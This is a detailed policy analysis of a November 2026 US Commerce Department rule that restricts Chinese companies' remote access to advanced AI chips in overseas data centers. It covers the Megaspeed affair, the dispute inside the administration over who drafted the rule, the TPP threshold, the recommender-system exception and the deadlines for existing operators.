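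Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covered AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that it normally uses to extend such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its rules already put these chips under US jurisdiction everywhere. This is consistent with the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which applies worldwide.

When the company was listed, the November rule already required licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia, and had done so since November 19. The listing made those licenses harder to get, because BIS usually refuses applications to supply a company on the Entity List, whereas it reviews applications under the November rule case by case. The listing also covers other American goods, software and technology.

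### Whether the affair caused the rule

The idea of restricting rentals predates the affair. Lawler's bill and BIS's warning about cloud providers both date from the spring of 2025, about a year and a half before the first reports about Huang. By mid-2026, The Edge Singapore described months of disagreement within the administration over China's access to advanced technology. BIS had just issued an advisory confirming that its 2023 restrictions on Chinese companies abroad still applied. BIS's review of overseas rentals in August also came before the scandal.

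BIS had probably also written much of the text before Huang resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published no later than November 12, cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was completing the rule. Drafting therefore started before the resignation, though not necessarily before the scandal, which was then two weeks old.

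"Long-awaited" suggests that work on the rule began before the scandal, so the affair was probably not its origin. It also means that Commerce had not yet issued the rule, and might never have done so. The Biden administration's "know your customer" rule for cloud companies, for example, never got past the proposal stage. The early start is therefore only weak evidence that Commerce would have issued the rule without the affair.

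The affair plausibly hastened the rule, as it seems to have hastened Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List. Other departments had wanted the company listed for months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, and Commerce had been investigating it since 2024. Commerce listed Megaspeed only after the affair became public and members of Congress demanded to know why it hadn't done so. The department was under the same pressure when it issued the rule. The Information noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Commerce and Justice issued their joint statement defending the Megaspeed investigation on November 16, the day the rule's text became public, according to 黃. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* includes both the rule and the listing among the steps the administration took "in the wake of" the scandal.

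The timing was also awkward for a new measure against China, because Trump was about to leave for a series of summits in Asia. He had defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's delay over Megaspeed as an effort to avoid upsetting China. That concern would normally have been a reason to wait until after the trip.

The timing could still be a coincidence. If BIS was studying rentals in August, a rule in November would not be surprising. Huang's absence may have helped the rule by removing an influential opponent, but nothing in the public record links the rule's date to his absence, and the rule stayed in force after he returned.

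The data center provision has little to do with what Megaspeed allegedly did. It depends on what the exporter knows, and a smuggler would hide the chips' real destination. Sending them to China was already illegal. The provision fits the rentals by ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech much better, and those were known before the scandal.

The license requirement for five countries is a closer match. BIS based it on the risk of diversion, which US officials suspect Megaspeed of, and it would have applied to the 17,544 chips that went to Malaysia, whoever owned the company. Megaspeed and the companies that BIS blacklisted with it are based in three of the five countries: Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. However, BIS could have chosen those three because of other smuggling cases, and none of the companies is in the other two, Indonesia and Brazil. A draft from before October 29 would show whether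 the five countries were a late addition.

On this evidence, the affair most likely sped up a rule that was already in preparation. It is much harder to tell whether Commerce would otherwise have issued the rule a few weeks later or left it unfinished. That depends partly on how much Commerce wanted the rule, and *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that Commerce said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it.

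## Who wrote the rule, and the dispute inside the administration

In the first sentence of its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

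BIS usually announces a major rule with a statement from the commerce secretary or the under secretary who runs the bureau. This release includes no statement from Howard Lutnick or Jeffrey Kessler.

### How BIS normally writes a rule

The Export Control Reform Act authorizes the commerce secretary to write export rules on the president's behalf, and requires the secretary to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS's Regulatory Policy Division normally drafts the text with the bureau's engineers and lawyers, then sends it to those three departments for comment. If the rule is significant, the White House budget office also collects objections from other interested agencies, which can include Treasury and the NSC. BIS revises the draft until the agencies agree or someone more senior settles the matter.

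Other departments have a say in every major BIS rule, and the White House often orders one. The NSC had a leading role in the first AI chip controls, in October 2022. The phrase "at the direction of" is therefore fairly ordinary, but "written by" is odd.

Treasury and the National Security Council most likely decided what the rule would require and wrote its central provisions, perhaps from an earlier draft by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and BIS staff fitted them into the Export Administration Regulations. Treasury has lawyers who could have drafted the main provisions, since it runs the US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. But the rule amends ten interlocking parts of the regulations, which is specialist work, and BIS lists two of its own division heads as the people to call with questions. The Information had also reported by November 12 that Commerce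 was completing the rule. Nobody has published a draft that would confirm this account.

The rule's official heading names only the Commerce Department and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It looks just like the heading of BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January policy on H200 sales.

### The meetings of November 5

Two Axios stories published on November 11 describe a fight between Lutnick and most of the president's other senior advisers over Nvidia chips reaching China. Both rely on unnamed sources.

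The first, by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*, is about a meeting in the White House Situation Room on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick why Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of smuggling chips, was not on the Entity List. Lutnick replied that he didn't know and would look into it. One source called this answer "bullshit", because Lutnick had personally received a memo about Megaspeed months earlier. White House and intelligence officials had reportedly been pressing Lutnick and his top advisers to act since the fall of 2025. When deputies discussed the subject in meetings, Kessler said the decision was Lutnick's.

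Later that day, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, continued the story, citing six people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, were also in the room, and all sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered that he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office at about 5 p.m. President Trump phoned Elon Musk, who also favored the controls. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China", and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

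According to the sources, this was the third time in 2026 that Trump had approved action against the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. The earlier approvals were in May and August.

Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied the main allegation, telling Axios that the account was false and that the two secretaries "had no such conversation". She did not immediately comment on the other allegations, including the one about the Oval Office.

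The sources may have had their own reasons to talk. Almost everyone who could have described these meetings was on Bessent's side, and Bessent and Lutnick have been rivals since both wanted to be Treasury secretary. However, Trump has publicly defended Lutnick's delay over Megaspeed as an effort to avoid upsetting China, which confirms the delay and matches the motive that Axios's sources gave.

That also makes it harder to believe that Lutnick simply defied the president three times. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change the president's mind, so perhaps the earlier approvals didn't last.

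Both stories are about companies suspected of diversion, Megaspeed in particular, and neither mentions rented chips or a rule about them. Trump's "Let's get it done" may also have covered the November rule, which BIS released 11 days later, but that is an inference from the timing. If Commerce was holding back on the rule, as it reportedly was on Megaspeed, that would explain why Treasury and the NSC took over the drafting.

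### "Commerce has the pen"

Bessent took the dispute public on November 13, the day after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. He told CNBC that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). War is the administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the trade representative's office. Whoever "has the pen" in government controls a document's wording and when it goes out.

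This is a fair description of how the list works. Commerce leads the committee that decides on additions. State, Defense and Energy are the other regular members, and Treasury takes part in some cases. The committee can add a company by majority vote, so if Bessent's account is right, Commerce could have been outvoted, though it isn't clear that the committee ever voted. But an addition takes effect only when BIS publishes it.

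When Axios checked the Federal Register, Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. This suggests that Lutnick's reluctance came from a general policy of not provoking China, and is some evidence against the idea that Commerce was protecting Megaspeed.

Bessent also said he was frustrated because Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). This is puzzling because Trump had approved sales of the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and a week later Bessent said that such chips needed no further restrictions. He may have meant chips newer than the H100 and H200 generation, which would include the Blackwell chips that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia.

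BIS dated its press release November 15, two days after Bessent's interview. The statement that Treasury had drafted the rule could have been a public retort to Bessent. It could also have been a way for Commerce to avoid blame in Beijing shortly before Trump's trip to Asia, or a simple acknowledgment of who did the work. Commerce hasn't explained the statement.

A day later, the administration formally defended Lutnick. In a joint statement on Megaspeed, Commerce and the US Department of Justice credited the investigation to "the excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick. They added that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that export penalties were 18 times as high as under Biden. The statement addresses the charge that Commerce ignored smuggling, but it doesn't mention the Entity List, which was Bessent's actual complaint.

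### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties wanted Lutnick to explain why Commerce had approved $4 billion in Nvidia sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’* (2026). Commerce may not have approved the sales, since they needed no license at the time unless Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. It is more useful to ask what Commerce knew about Megaspeed's ownership and why it didn't step in.

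Critics soon also questioned Commerce's licensing of direct sales to China. On November 19, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures for H200 and MI325X approvals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the approvals raised doubts about Commerce's national security reviews, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that some former Commerce officials also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

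John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule itself, calling it "an important step" on the day the text appeared. His statement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), presents it as an ordinary Commerce rule and doesn't mention Treasury or the NSC.

Lutnick's plans to testify before the Senate Banking Committee changed several times. The committee oversees export controls and has held the Remote Access Security Act since January without advancing it. On November 13 a US official said Lutnick would appear on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. The White House then told Lutnick not to go, several people told Semafor, but by December 1 he had agreed to testify (Political Wire's *Lutnick Reverses and Will Testify Before Congress* (2026) quotes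 the Semafor story). That news came hours after Jensen Huang finished lengthy closed-door testimony to two House committees, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*.

On December 2 the plan changed from a public hearing to a private interview, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*. Lutnick was under growing pressure to testify in public. That evening he promised to do so in a social media post, which Vaillancourt (2026) described in *Embattled Trump Goon Vows Public Showdown in Wild Crashout*. The next day the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick, then still commerce secretary, would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on December 17.

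### What the authorship may mean in practice

The rule legally belongs to Commerce, whoever drafted it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the ordinary law on challenging regulations in court, so a company probably couldn't overturn this one by arguing that the wrong department wrote it.

Authorship could matter more for interpretation. Companies that don't understand a phrase in the EAR ask BIS, which replies with advisory opinions and published answers. If BIS staff didn't choose the words, they may have to ask Treasury what a phrase was supposed to cover, or work it out for themselves. Morrison Foerster already describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deals as "significant but contestable". BIS will have to defend those assertions even if they came from another department.

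The sentence in BIS's press release also creates a small legal risk. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, partly on the theory that the agency knows what it meant. A company fighting a penalty could now quote the sentence to argue that this theory doesn't apply. The argument is fairly weak, because BIS adopted the text as its own.

The largest effect may be on licensing, because the departments that reportedly wrote the rule don't decide who gets a license. BIS handles the applications. Under a 1995 executive order, State, Defense and Energy can review any of them, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the president. Treasury and the NSC have no regular role in this process, though the NSC can intervene informally.

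The rule also gives reviewers a lot of discretion, since it calls for case-by-case review of applications from data centers with Chinese customers. Commerce used the same standard for the H200 and approved about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had requested. If Lutnick is as worried about a trade war as Axios's sources say, Commerce could approve enough rentals to weaken the rule without amending it. That seems unlikely while Congress is examining his earlier approvals, but that scrutiny may end while the rule is still in force.

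Commerce has a similar advantage in revising the rule. Comments go to BIS, which would normally draft any changes, although Treasury and the NSC could object before publication. Commerce can also add to the list of five countries where advanced chips now need a license. The commerce secretary makes that decision "in consultation with" the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts. Consultation doesn't give Rubio a veto, and the provision gives Treasury no role.

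## The license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies

A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of advanced chips if the person making it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies.

The requirement is an end-use control, which depends on what someone will do with an item. Most earlier chip controls depended on the chips' destination or the company receiving them. An end-use control can require a license even when the destination and recipient do not, such as for a shipment to a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka.

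### The chips and the transactions

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips and servers under 3A090 and 4A090, versions that also perform encryption (5A002.z and 5A992.z), and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which does no computing until a manufacturer packages it with a processor.

The license is for moving the chips or changing their use. In the Jakarta deal, the server manufacturer Aivres would now need one before shipping 32 racks of Blackwell chips to Indosat, because it knew that Indosat would rent them to INF Tech. INF Tech would not need a license to log in, and Indosat would not be exporting anything when it sent the results to Shanghai. (Since November 19 a shipment to Indonesia needs a license in any case, but § 744.24 would apply in the same way to a deal in Norway.)

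*米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, concludes that the rule requires a license to supply computing power itself, as if that were an export. This is a more accurate description of the rule's purpose than of its text.

The requirement depends on what the data center as a whole supplies to Chinese companies, not on who will use the chips in a particular shipment. Suppose a data center in Norway rents 800 H100s to Tencent, which is enough to exceed the threshold, and then orders another 1,000 for a Norwegian bank. Read literally, § 744.24 requires a license for the bank's chips too. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which would make sense on this reading.

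The requirement also applies when the chips are built into a foreign product, because Section 744.24 keeps them subject to control inside it. Under the *de minimis* exemption, a foreign-made product is normally outside the EAR if controlled American parts account for no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. Without Section 744.24's provision, a Japanese company might be able to build a $100 million prefabricated data center around $20 million of American chips and ship it to a site that serves Tencent. The exemption was probably never much use for ordinary AI servers, since the chips make up most of their cost.

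According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption is unavailable if there is knowledge of the prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain". It is unclear whether a company could lose the exemption if only its supplier knew of that use.

### What the exporter has to know

The license requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Awareness of a high probability is enough, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

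Aivres is an easy case because it helped to arrange the rental. Datasection's suppliers would be a less clear case. Datasection has not confirmed that its large customer is Tencent, but a supplier that had read the Financial Times story could hardly deny being aware of a high probability that it was. It would be harder to show that the supplier knew how much computing power Tencent was getting, which also matters.

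The case is harder still when a data center orders its chips before it has any customers. If the data center is in Johor, where Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power, its supplier might expect some of them to become customers without knowing which ones or how much they will want. BIS expects exporters to investigate, but a general expectation about the local market is weak evidence that an exporter knew the data center would serve Chinese companies.

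The standard is still much easier for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to meet than the one in its May 2025 policy statement, which also required knowledge of a weapons or military intelligence use. Section 744.24 applies whatever a model's purpose, except for recommender systems, so it covers even a chatbot that helps children with their homework. It also covers running a finished model, which the 2025 statement did not. BIS justifies this on the grounds that the computing power could support, among other things, better weapons, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation".

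### Which customers count as Chinese

A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS has applied the same test to companies that receive chips since November 2023. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the test came from an earlier end-use control, § 744.23, and the AI Diffusion Rule put it in § 742.6. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the test still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Section 744.24 extends the test to companies that only use the chips remotely.

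The test depends on a company's headquarters because its country of incorporation is often a poor indicator of whether it is Chinese. Tencent and Alibaba are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but their headquarters are in Shenzhen and Hangzhou, so both count as Chinese.

The test is less clear for companies that move. A startup with no Chinese parent company that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore would seem to pass, even if most of its engineers stayed in Beijing. BIS might argue that the startup's real headquarters had never moved.

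BIS wants data centers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. 日本時事新聞 reports that the purpose is to prevent evasion through reorganizations and spinoffs. But this search covers more than the license requirement does. For example, a Chinese fund with a 10% stake in a Canadian startup is a part owner but not the startup's ultimate parent. A data center that discovers such a stake has reason to look further, but may not need to apply for a license.

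### Computing power "for" a Chinese company

The license requirement covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, whether the access is "direct or indirect". It would therefore cover computing power that Datasection provides to Tencent through a third party. It also applies regardless of where the users of the final product live. ByteDance wanted Aolani's chips partly to serve customers around the world, but ByteDance would still be the company getting the computing power.

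A customer with no Chinese owners can also bring a data center under the rule. According to 日本時事新聞, computing power is "for" a Chinese company if the customer is known to be training an AI model on the company's behalf, taking part in the training or providing the model. Without this provision, Alibaba could hire a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips, train a model and send it the result.

"Providing" a model is the vaguest of these. If a Malaysian bank runs one of Alibaba's freely downloadable models for its own staff, the rule probably doesn't apply, because the bank uses the computing power and Alibaba gets none of it. The rule is harder to apply if a French AI company runs its own model in Singapore and sells access to a carmaker in Shanghai. The French company is arguably providing a model for a Chinese company. But the same chips serve hundreds of other customers, often at the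 same moment, and no particular number of them is assigned to the carmaker, so it is hard to say how much TPP the carmaker is getting.

### How many chips reach the threshold

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. To calculate this, multiply the number of chips by the TPP of each one:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip

An H100 has the same processing speed as an H200, so its TPP is also 15,832. A customer with 757 H100s has a total TPP of 11,984,824, just below the threshold. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, just above it. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a customer can have up to 333 of them and stay below the threshold.

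Blackwell servers often come in racks of 72 chips. It takes five racks to exceed the threshold, so the 32 racks in Jakarta were well over it. Buying 334 B200s would cost about $18 million at the price Datasection agreed for its Osaka site, about $54,400 per chip. Renting them at the rate in its customer contract would cost about $9 million a year, which a well-funded startup could afford.

日本時事新聞 notes that 12 million equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800, one of the minimum scores for a chip under 3A090.a. BIS may have arrived at the number this way. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips it allows falls with each generation. Exceeding it would take 2,404 A100s, the chip BIS targeted with its first AI controls in 2022.

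The table compares the threshold with a known Chinese training cluster and some of the overseas deals described earlier. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
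| DeepSeek-V3 training, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | about 83 million | about 7 |
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | about 180 million | 15 |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | about 36,000 B200s | about 1.3 billion | about 108 |

None of these cases is close to the threshold, but a Chinese company could still do some serious work below it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is 57 days on 2,048 chips. The same number of chip-hours would take about five months on 757 H100s. V3 dates from December 2024, and the leading companies now use far larger clusters, so the threshold tightly limits a company trying to match them but is less restrictive for a university or a small lab.

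Supplying a small data center may require a license even if the threshold isn't met. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS maintains that its older controls already apply when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data center and takes more than 50% of its computing power. If a site has 400 H100s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese startup, the startup has about 4.7 million TPP, well short of 12 million, but on BIS's view supplying the site could still require a license under the older controls. Morrison Foerster considers this one of several contestable claims about existing law.

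### Adding up customers and sites

The calculation is simple when one Chinese company leases a fixed number of chips in one building, but when there are several customers, it is unclear whether to add up their computing power. Suppose 80 Chinese startups each rent 10 H100s from the same data center. Together they have about 12.7 million TPP, but each has only 158,320. BIS's description of § 744.24 refers to computing power for "an entity", as does Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS's summary of the same provision refers to "companies", as does Morrison Foerster. The singular suggests a separate limit for each customer, while the plural suggests a combined limit. Separate limits fit the rule's purpose better, because 80 unrelated startups can't easily pool their chips to train one large model. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful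 operator will still add up its Chinese customers' computing power.

Cloud companies also sell computing power on demand from a shared pool. If a Chinese customer typically uses 100 chips but could call on 5,000, it is unclear which number counts. BIS's description refers to "access", which suggests the larger number. Duration is another difficulty because TPP is a rate, so a weekend's use of 800 H100s has the same aggregate TPP as a three-year lease of them.

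The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of three neighboring buildings and rent all 2,100 to ByteDance without a license. The links can be digital, so the buildings may be in different countries.

That definition seems to fit large cloud companies well, because they routinely copy data between sites and move work to wherever there is room. On the broadest reading, a cloud company's entire worldwide network could be a single group, and modest sales to Chinese customers from sites in Singapore, Frankfurt and São Paulo could together exceed the threshold. Chips for any of those sites might then need a license. BIS may not have intended this, and Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up sites are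 both important subjects for public comments.

A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several operators whose data centers are not connected. It would need four such sites to get 3,000 H100s. This would work reasonably well for running finished models, because each site can handle its own share of users' requests, but badly for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If the company connected the sites itself to train across them, they might become linked data centers, though the operators could reasonably object that they did not link them.

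The approach is also impractical at large scale. ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's remote access was 1.03 million H100-equivalents. Splitting that into portions below the threshold would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centers.

### When a data center changes customers

A data center may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but sign one a year later. The original exporter did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this. BIS therefore requires a license for the later change from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer".

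The license requirement applies because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. If a company in Osaka stops renting its chips to a Japanese drugmaker and starts renting them to Tencent, it needs a license, even though the chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company took no part in the original sale, for example because it bought the chips secondhand from another Japanese company.

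Since November 2026, BIS has had an end-use control that defines the use partly by the number and ownership of a data center's customers. It had no such control before. An operator might argue that nothing has changed because it is still renting out computing power, but that argument is now weaker. A court might still have to decide whether BIS can define a use so broadly, because doing so comes close to regulating the rental itself.

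It may also be unclear which company should apply for the license. Megaspeed, for example, rented space for its chips in other companies' data centers. In such an arrangement, one company owns the building, another owns the chips, and a third may run the cloud service and be the only one that knows who the customers are. BIS's wording could cover any of them. The most natural applicant is the company that signs the Chinese customer, since its decision changes how the chips are used.

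A data center could start serving a Chinese company without doing anything, if a Chinese company bought one of its customers. If Alibaba bought a Singaporean startup that was renting 1,000 H100s in Norway, the startup's ultimate parent would become Chinese on the day the deal closed. Under BIS's description, the data center would have begun providing a significant volume of computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, although it is debatable whether the operator would have made a "transfer". Operators will probably want contracts that require customers to warn them of such deals and let the operator end the service.

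(Data centers that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a license.)

### Data centers inside the United States

BIS refers to "overseas" data centers in the rule's summary, but to data centers "wherever located" in its description of § 744.24. On its own, the second phrase would include data centers in the United States.

The section most likely doesn't apply to data centers in the United States, because delivering chips to Virginia, whether from California or from TSMC in Taiwan, is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. "Wherever located" therefore probably means in any foreign country, including close allies such as Japan and Britain.

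An American data center could still count toward the threshold if it is linked to one abroad. Suppose a cloud company rents ByteDance 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Dublin, and the two sites work as one. Neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they provide about 15.8 million TPP. BIS could argue that new chips for Dublin need a license, even though chips sent to Virginia don't. That argument would depend on whether "linked data centers" include American ones.

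This leaves Chinese companies with a legal way to rent large amounts of computing power in the United States, even though the rule is meant to keep it from them. The loophole may be less serious than it seems, because US authorities can inspect data centers and demand their records much more easily in the United States than in Malaysia. But if the computing power itself is the danger, its location shouldn't matter much. Closing the loophole would probably require legislation such as the Remote Access Security Act.

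The exemption for American companies is part of the five-country provision, and BIS describes no similar exemption from § 744.24. New chips for an American company's data center in Malaysia would therefore still need a license if the data center supplied ByteDance with more than the permitted amount.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products, posts or videos to show each person. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for this because recommendations are central to TikTok. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

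According to 日本時事新聞, the definition requires the system to be designed and used solely to rank, filter and recommend products or content based on information such as users' behavior and purchases. An AI that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify, and neither does a larger system that contains one. The exception also has a reporting requirement.

So a program that selects the next video for a TikTok user qualifies, but a shopping assistant that writes replies to customers doesn't, even if it mainly recommends shoes. This distinction is becoming harder to apply because some newer recommender systems use language models to interpret product descriptions, or predict a user's next choice much as a language model predicts the next word. A system that produces only a ranked list arguably generates no new content, but if it contains a language model that could write text,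 BIS might treat the whole system as generative.

Verifying how the chips are used is likely to be the larger problem. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A company that rents out whole servers often can't see what its customers run on them, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep that private. An operator may have to rely mostly on the customer's word and indirect signs, such as the pattern of electricity use.

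How BIS treats mixed use also matters. If ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s and uses 700 for recommendations and 300 for a chatbot, the chatbot's share is about 4.7 million TPP. If the recommender's share doesn't count, ByteDance is below the threshold. If the exception applies only when all the computing power goes to recommendations, the full 15.8 million counts and the data center needs a license for new chips. The description in 日本時事新聞, which refers to using computing power *only* for recommender systems, fits the second interpretation somewhat better.

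(Congress took a different view of recommender systems in 2024, when it passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Part of the concern was that China's government could influence what Americans saw. BIS is concerned here with military and intelligence uses of computing power, so the two positions are compatible, but "weaponized disinformation" is on its own list of dangers.)

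### What case-by-case review means

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case and could approve or deny them. It could also attach conditions to a license, such as a limit on how many chips Chinese customers may use or a requirement to report what they use the chips for.

The January policy on H200 sales to China gives some idea of what BIS might demand. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to have "rigorous" procedures for screening customers and preventing unauthorized remote access. That policy does not govern § 744.24, but BIS could easily ask a data center in Malaysia for the same procedures. The January policy also restricted case-by-case review to chips under a performance limit. BIS mentions no such limit when it describes the review policy for the data center provision, so an application for Blackwell chips would seem to get the same treatment as one for H200s.

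Case-by-case review is more lenient than the policy for direct sales. BIS presumes that it will deny a license to ship B200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou, or to a facility that Alibaba owns in Malaysia. If a Malaysian company owned the same chips and rented them to Alibaba, § 744.24 would call for case-by-case review. The difference is defensible because an independent owner can cut off a customer, while chips sold to Alibaba are hard to take back. But it is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated aim of bringing remote access into line with physical shipments. If BIS approved many of these applications, renting abroad would remain the best legal way for a Chinese company to use Nvidia's newest chips.

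BIS does not appear to expect much extra paperwork. It estimated that the whole rule would add a net 970 or so filings a year, 440 hours of work and $16,720 in costs, according to 日本時事新聞. That averages about 27 minutes per filing, at $38 an hour, although these are net figures and simple reports may account for much of the total. That would be very little time for a data center operator to establish who ultimately owns its customers, add up their computing power across linked sites and explain to BIS why it should be allowed to serve them.

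## Data centers already serving Chinese customers, and how the rule is enforced

When the November rule came out, companies such as Aolani and Datasection were already renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, or preparing to rent out many more. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave these data centers 90 days from November 19, 2026 to obtain a license. An operator that keeps serving Chinese customers without a license after February 17, 2027 will "face future export restrictions".

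The deadline applies to operators that were already providing a significant volume of computing power, meaning more than 12 million aggregate TPP, before the rule was published. BIS mentions the exemption for recommender systems immediately afterward, so the exemption presumably applies to these operators too.

### Who has 90 days and who doesn't

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the whole rule "takes effect in 90 days". This is wrong. The rule took effect on publication, as both Morrison Foerster and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explain, and the 90 days are a grace period for existing services. (The same article gives existing operators 90 days from the effective date. If both statements were true, their deadline would be in May 2027.)

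The difference matters most to an operator that wants to expand. It can keep running the chips it has until February, but since November 19 its suppliers have needed a license to send it more. An operator that had signed a Chinese customer but not yet started serving it doesn't seem to get the 90-day grace period. Nscale may be in that position if the 6,000 chips Tencent is to get in Indonesia were not yet running.

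Shipments already on their way have a separate grace period. Morrison Foerster describes it as a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments, which would end on December 19, 2026, if counted from November 19. BIS has put similar clauses in many earlier rules, usually for goods that needed no license before and were already aboard a carrier to fill an actual order. On that pattern, a server rack on a truck to the airport on November 19 could continue to its destination, but one still in the warehouse could not, even if the customer had paid for it months earlier.

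### One operator's choices

Suppose an operator has 5,000 B200s in Japan and rents them all to Tencent in a three-year, $406 million deal. Datasection announced roughly these terms for its Osaka site, though it hasn't named the customer.

The operator could apply for a license, but it would have to obtain the license by February 17. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. At that speed, the operator would need to apply by December 17. Its application would probably take longer than most, because the average covers about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods, and few of them can have involved thousands of Blackwell chips and a Chinese technology company. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also found that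 BIS had become slower on average, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. It is unclear what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline.

The operator could instead drop Tencent. That would cost it about $135 million a year until it found other customers, and Tencent might sue. Contracts often excuse a company from doing something that has become illegal, but BIS has not clearly made this service illegal. BIS has threatened to restrict the operator's future purchases, so Tencent could argue that the operator is still free to perform the contract and is choosing not to.

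The operator could avoid needing a license by shrinking the service, but Tencent could then keep only 333 B200s, and the operator would have to find customers for the other 4,667.

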